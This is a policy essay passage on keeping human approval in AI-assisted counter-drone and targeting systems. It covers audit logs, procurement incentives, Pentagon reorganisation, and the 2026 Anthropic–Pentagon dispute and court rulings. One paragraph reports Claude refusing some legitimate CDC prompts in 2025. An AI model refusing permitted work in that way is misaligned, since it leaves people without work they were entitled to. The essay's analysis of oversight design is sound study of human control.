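Incident-reporting rules leave a different gap. US forces must report possible violations of the law of war, but the mistake in entry 413 was probably not a violation, and a unit could treat it as an ordinary loss of equipment. The Senate's proposal to have the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress might not cover it either, because an interceptor that needs human approval to fire probably counts as semi-autonomous. A specification should therefore define a reportable incident by its result, such as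 any engagement of a friendly or civilian object, regardless of the weapon's category or who was at fault.

### Who gets to read the log

The commander needs the log first, because the post's call list is missing a unit and another friendly drone may fly tonight. But the commander also chose the staffing and the periods of pre-authorisation, so someone else should read the log too. In Nayak and colleagues' scoring system for cyber weapons, a weapon gets full marks for auditability only if a body outside the unit that used it can review a retained log of its actions. It gets zero if no log of individual actions survives the operation. An approval step could reasonably adopt the requirement for full marks as its minimum.

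Military investigators need whole entries, including the screen copies. The ICRC and the Geneva Academy have published 16 guidelines on investigating violations of the law of armed conflict. The guidelines begin with how forces record information and decide which incidents require an investigation. The post therefore needs someone who can freeze the record after an incident, before routine deletion removes the camera pictures.

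An inspector general can look for patterns across many units. In April 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General announced its *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, which examines how far the services have followed the task force's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. This outside scrutiny is useful, but inspectors would also need data on the outcomes of engagements, because a service could follow the policy perfectly and still approve the wrong ones.

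Legislators need totals for recommendations, refusals, confirmed wrong engagements and missed threats, along with catch rates in exercises. They rarely need to know what one operator did at a given moment. A court judging one incident needs the full entry and evidence that nobody has altered it. The hashes can provide that evidence.

Secrecy is the strongest objection to wide access. An enemy could learn from the log the radar's range, how many interceptors are left and what the classifier gets wrong, and use this to plan a raid. That justifies restricting who reads the log and delaying publication of the totals, perhaps by a year, but not keeping no log or keeping the only copy at the post. The harder problem is that officials who decide what is secret may also have an interest in hiding mistakes, so at least one reader with full clearance should work outside the chain of command that ran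 the engagement. In the dispute over Israel's Lavender system, for example, such a reader could check the claim that officers spent 20 seconds on each name without publishing any intelligence, if the army has a record of those times.

The volume of data is manageable. Video of a 200-second engagement at 5 megabits per second takes up 125 megabytes, so 1,000 engagements take up 125 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. Raw radar data can be far larger, but the post could delete them after a few weeks unless an incident occurs.

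Reading 1,000 entries, 990 of them approvals, would take 167 hours at ten minutes each. An auditor could instead read every refusal, every engagement with a known bad outcome and a random sample of 100 approvals. The sample would take about 17 hours. If 40 of the 990 approvals were wrong, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be only about 1 per cent, though the auditor would still have to recognise an error when reading one.

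Fear of blame is harder to address. Operators who expect a prosecutor to read every word may stop thinking aloud, stop pressing "can't tell" and give reasons that a lawyer would like. One remedy is to separate using the log to fix the system from using it for discipline. A safety team reads everything and does not pass honest mistakes to the officers who decide on discipline, but it does pass on signs of a possible crime, such as a deliberate attack on a civilian drone or a falsified entry. Operators may not fully trust this separation, particularly if the same colonel is in charge of both teams. They are more likely to trust it after seeing a case like entry 413 lead headquarters to explain the harm figure and the post to correct its call list, without a reprimand for operator 7.

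## Commercial and institutional pressures

Headquarters lowered the harm figure behind entry 413 at 17:42 and gave no reason. Suppose an investigator finds the officer who changed it responsible. Two drones had got past the post that week, and a superior had asked why neighbouring posts were launching twice as many interceptors. The officer lowered the figure to bring the post into line with them. Over the next year, a budget office could still remove the second approver on raid nights, a software update could show operators the recommendation before they make their first judgment instead of after, and a new commander could inherit a pre-authorisation that has been extended from ten minutes to an hour.

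All these people had defensible reasons, and none wanted to take the decision away from the operator. The post still has an approval gate, and its commander can still say that a human is in the loop.

### What buyers test and pay for

It is easy to specify speed in a contract. In the raid example, the machine's steps take 20 seconds and the operator's review takes 12, for a total of 32. If a contract requires a launch within 25 seconds of detection, the supplier can pay for a faster classifier or redesign the screen so that the review takes 5 seconds. The redesign costs almost nothing, and the finished system meets the contract even though nobody decided that 5 seconds was enough time for the review.

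Demonstrations can have the same effect. Suppose the army compares two versions of the post's software at a firing range, one with an approval gate and one that launches interceptors automatically. The range staff fly 20 drones, all representing enemy drones. The approver from the earlier examples approves 81 per cent of correct recommendations, and interceptors hit 70 per cent of the time. The version with the gate brings down about 11 drones and the automatic version 14. Because there are no friendly or civilian aircraft in the test, every refusal is a mistake, and the gate can only reduce the number of drones brought down.

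Now the range staff add five friendly drones. The automatic version hits three or four of them, and the version with the gate hits about one. The post counts each hostile drone stopped as a gain of $2 million and each wrong hit as a loss of $5 million, so the version with the gate is worth about $18 million and the automatic version $10.5 million. The software and the operator are the same as before, but the mix of drones is different.

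Much of the public evidence for targeting software does not show how often human reviewers catch the software's errors. The Maven exercises, for example, did not count how many wrong labels the analysts rejected.

Suppliers can also offer to reduce staffing. Staffing one seat day and night takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works perhaps 1,750 of them. At $80,000 each, one approver's seat costs $400,000 a year, as much as one of the post's missiles. Cutting the seat saves that money and frees five people whom the army may badly need elsewhere. But a claim such as "one operator for 20 interceptors" does not show whether that operator still has time to check targets. A buyer can find out by asking how many reviews one approver makes in the busiest minute.

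Staff cuts are also hard to reverse, because the people who could identify a drone without software either leave or lose practice. The Senate committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association.

### Settings that drift and data the supplier keeps

Customers have different rules on human approval, and it is cheaper to build one product with a switch for automatic engagement than to build two products. Palantir, for example, lets its military customers choose how much to automate. Automatic mode can be useful in a raid too large for anyone to review, but it may stay on afterwards. A commander might allow ten minutes of automatic fire, but if the software sets no time limit, the next shift could find the interceptors still in automatic mode and assume this is normal. A software update may also restore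 a factory default that the unit had changed.

The remedy is to make automatic mode inconvenient to use. The switch could require a physical key, return the system to human approval when a timer runs out, and record every change of mode in the decision log. The key has to be near enough to use when jamming cuts off headquarters, so the post's commander would probably hold it.

Testing creates another kind of dependence on the supplier. To find out how often the classifier mistakes survey drones for attack drones, a tester needs labelled recordings of both and has to know which recordings the supplier used for training, because a classifier tends to do well on examples it has already seen. The supplier holds this information and has commercial reasons to keep it private, since competitors could copy the data and a published error rate could lose the supplier its next contract. If the contract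 doesn't settle who owns the recordings from the post's radar, the army may have to ask permission to use them, even though its own equipment collected them.

The army can partly avoid this by keeping some recordings that the supplier never sees. Customers can also run the tests themselves. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute described below, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the security and behaviour of each new version of Anthropic's model Claude before operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. Those tests compare the model's answers with baselines and human responses, so they don't measure whether an operator would notice a wrong answer.

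Independent testing also depends on funding. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds. The Senate committee's bill would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt.

### Commanders' scores and fear of rivals

Suppose the post's commander reports only the number of hostile drones brought down each month. In the earlier month with 50 recommendations, removing the gate would raise that number by more than a fifth, from about 23 to 28. The post would also hit about five more friendly or civilian drones, but other units and the surveyor would bear those losses, so the commander's report would not include them.

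It is reasonable to count the threats a post stops, because people work at the depot. The count misleads only when wrong hits are recorded against someone else. A superior could correct this by recording every wrong hit against the post that caused it. In contrast, the counter-drone memos that record delay as a "risk of inaction" encourage faster action, although they concern permission to use equipment rather than decisions to fire.

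Fear of rivals puts pressure on governments to remove human approval. The argument is that an enemy who removes it will act faster and defeat anyone who keeps it. This is persuasive when the enemy's speed reduces the time a defender has to respond, as with a missile five seconds away. But it is a poor argument for hurrying a planned strike on a building, because the enemy's approval procedure doesn't affect how long an officer needs to check whether the building is now a school.

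ARI describes a push across two US administrations to treat AI adoption as a race, in which officials consider delay worse than unresolved safety problems. It adds that the results are hard to undo because procurement programmes gain supporters, units come to depend on the equipment, and doctrine adapts to it. ARI wants Congress to act soon, so it has a reason to stress urgency, but it is probably right about dependence. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude, even though it considered Claude a security risk.

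### The reorganisation for speed

The Pentagon made two organisational changes in 2026 to field unmanned weapons faster. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in the middle of the year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. An official who manages many programmes together can move money between them more easily, and "direct reporting" implies fewer managers between that official and the department's leaders.

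On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and said the lesson from Ukraine was that forces need a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". An interim team, Project Agincourt, will connect operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles and move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

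Rapid software updates could help human control. An operator who complains on Monday that the screen hides a drone's climb might have a better screen by Friday. But if the supplier delivers a new classifier every two weeks and a hidden-error test takes four weeks, the unit will never have a valid test result for the software it is using. The unit could receive screen fixes quickly and classifier updates only after testing, provided that someone has the authority to hold an update back.

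Vincent's report of the announcement mentions no safeguard for human control. Vincent quotes the command's approved mission from a memo of 30 November. The mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and keep up combat power "while winning the cost exchange", and it does not mention human judgment. This omission doesn't remove any existing rule, because Directive 3000.09 will still apply to the command's weapons, however it is rewritten. The emphasis on cost matters more, because a cost model that counts price but not harm can produce a different recommendation of effector from one that counts both.

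Suppliers will also influence what the military thinks it needs. Hegseth announced a second effort, Project Meridian, to identify the technology that future wars will require. Its co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey know what engineers can build, but their companies could profit from the project's conclusions.

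The new command needs legislation, which gives Congress some influence over it. The Senate committee had itself recommended a command for robotic and autonomous systems. But under the November memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if the legislation does not pass, so delay in Congress would not necessarily stop the work.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

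US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, while those limits were in force.

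In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". No treaty or US policy requires a person to approve each engagement, so lawful uses include some weapons that fire without approval, and Anthropic's limit was stricter than the law.

Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

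At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act. Invoking the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

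The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

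Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during operations, that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that it had become hostile in the press. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

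### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

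The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that continuing to integrate Claude was a security risk under a 2018 procurement law (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that Lin had accepted.

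| Measure | Court | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | California | Unlawful; government appeal open in October |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | California | Unlawful; government appeal open in October |
| Exclusion under the older defence procurement law | California | Unlawful; government appeal open in October |
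| Exclusion under the 2018 procurement law | D.C. Circuit | Upheld; Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as still under way in November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but it cannot use the broader measures unless the appeal restores them.

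Refusing has been expensive for Anthropic, which told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The company also warned in its stock market prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that, in asking for a rehearing, the company argued that the ruling exposes other American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Even without another case, a supplier with less money is likely to conclude that refusing is risky.

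### Whether a supplier should set limits

The government's case rests on democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may decline military business, but not that it may embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The case is also practical, since an operator with 30 seconds to decide can't call a company for permission, and armed forces that rely on several suppliers could face several sets of limits in one operation.

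Anthropic's case is based on its knowledge of the product. A missile maker can state that its missile fails below a certain temperature without being seen as vetoing winter operations. Amodei similarly argued that the limits came from how the models behave, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. A customer who disagrees can test the product or buy another.

The two positions conflict less than the public exchanges suggest. An elected government should decide whether its forces use autonomous weapons, and a supplier should be free to say that its product isn't good enough for that use. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. The courts disagree about how much further it can go.

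Anthropic weakened the reliability argument by also maintaining that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that better software would not remove. A limit based on reliability should come with a test for lifting it, such as an error rate on an agreed set of cases. The government's position also has a gap. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If these concerns justify distrusting Claude, they also justify caution about putting any similar model in a weapon.

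Anthropic's limit would have been a weak safeguard even if the Pentagon had accepted it. It existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce it. The limit also did not cover an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds on Claude's advice, because a human approved it.

### What other AI companies agreed to

The January order covers all Pentagon contracts for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors face the same clause. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

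OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, so his assessment is not neutral. In principle, software that blocks certain requests can do more than a contract term, because it works even when the supplier can't see the request. Such a layer can have an effect, including on legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version.

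How much a safety layer protects depends on what it blocks and who can turn it off. A layer that blocks only unlawful requests adds no restriction beyond "any lawful use", and if the customer controls the layer, the customer can change it like any other software setting.

### Which counter-pressures have worked

Limits on automated engagement have lasted best when the customer wanted them. The Royal Air Force, for example, asked for the change that let a person select the Brimstone missile's target. Anthropic set limits as a supplier, and they lasted until its customer objected. The purchase contract is therefore the most promising place to require human approval.

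For the post, the army could use the contract to set the interceptor's approval rules, require a physical key for automatic mode, and establish that the army owns all recordings from its radar. It could also withhold a fifth of the price until its own crew passes a hidden-error test with the new software.

The numbers in that last clause must be set carefully. If the pass mark is a catch rate of 70 per cent on 40 planted errors, a crew whose true rate is exactly 70 per cent would fail about 42 per cent of the time by chance, and the supplier would reasonably refuse to sign. With 200 planted errors and a pass mark of 65 per cent, the same crew would fail about 5 per cent of the time. The contract should also limit refusals of correct recommendations, because otherwise the supplier could pass by making operators suspicious of every recommendation.

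ARI proposes a requirement of this kind for the whole US military. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability, and publish a standard summary of its training data, known failures and suitable uses. The timing is sensible because buyers have the most influence before they sign. But certifying the software alone can't show what happens when a tired crew uses it, so the buyer would still need the crew test.

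The Senate committee's bill would put design requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let operators intervene in or end an engagement, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would record failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and neither set of provisions has yet constrained any weapon.

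Governments have rarely tried using export conditions to preserve human approval of engagements. The maker of the Bullfrog gun is selling it to South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whose forces do not have to follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. An exporting government could license only a version with no automatic mode. A buyer might alter the software to add one, though a mechanical lock would make this harder than a promise not to do it. A buyer might also go to a less demanding seller.

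Staff refusal has a mixed record. In 2018 protests by Google employees led the company to leave Project Maven, but the programme continued with other contractors. In 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts. Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other, and the Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" rule. Employees can make a contract embarrassing or slow it down, but they are unlikely to determine what appears on an operator's screen unless they design it.

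### Questions for a supplier and a commander

A reviewer should ask to see the answers demonstrated where possible, because both people may sincerely believe the post has a human in the loop.

For the supplier:

- What does the weapon do if nobody touches the controls? Show me now, in every mode.
- Who can change that, with what key or password, and does an update ever reset it?
- In your last demonstration, how many objects should the system have left alone, and how many did it engage?
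- How many reviews did one approver make in the busiest minute you have tested?
- Which recordings may our testers keep and use without asking you?
- What did the last update change, and which tests did anyone repeat afterwards?
- For which uses do you consider the product too unreliable, and what result would change your mind?

For the commander:

- When did an operator last refuse a recommendation, and what happened to that operator?
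- How many hours did the interceptors spend in automatic mode last month, and who ordered each period?
- Which monthly figure does your superior look at first?
- When the post hits a friendly drone, whose report shows the loss?
- Who can hold back a software update, and has anyone ever done it?
- If the supplier withdrew the software tomorrow, could your crew still identify a drone?
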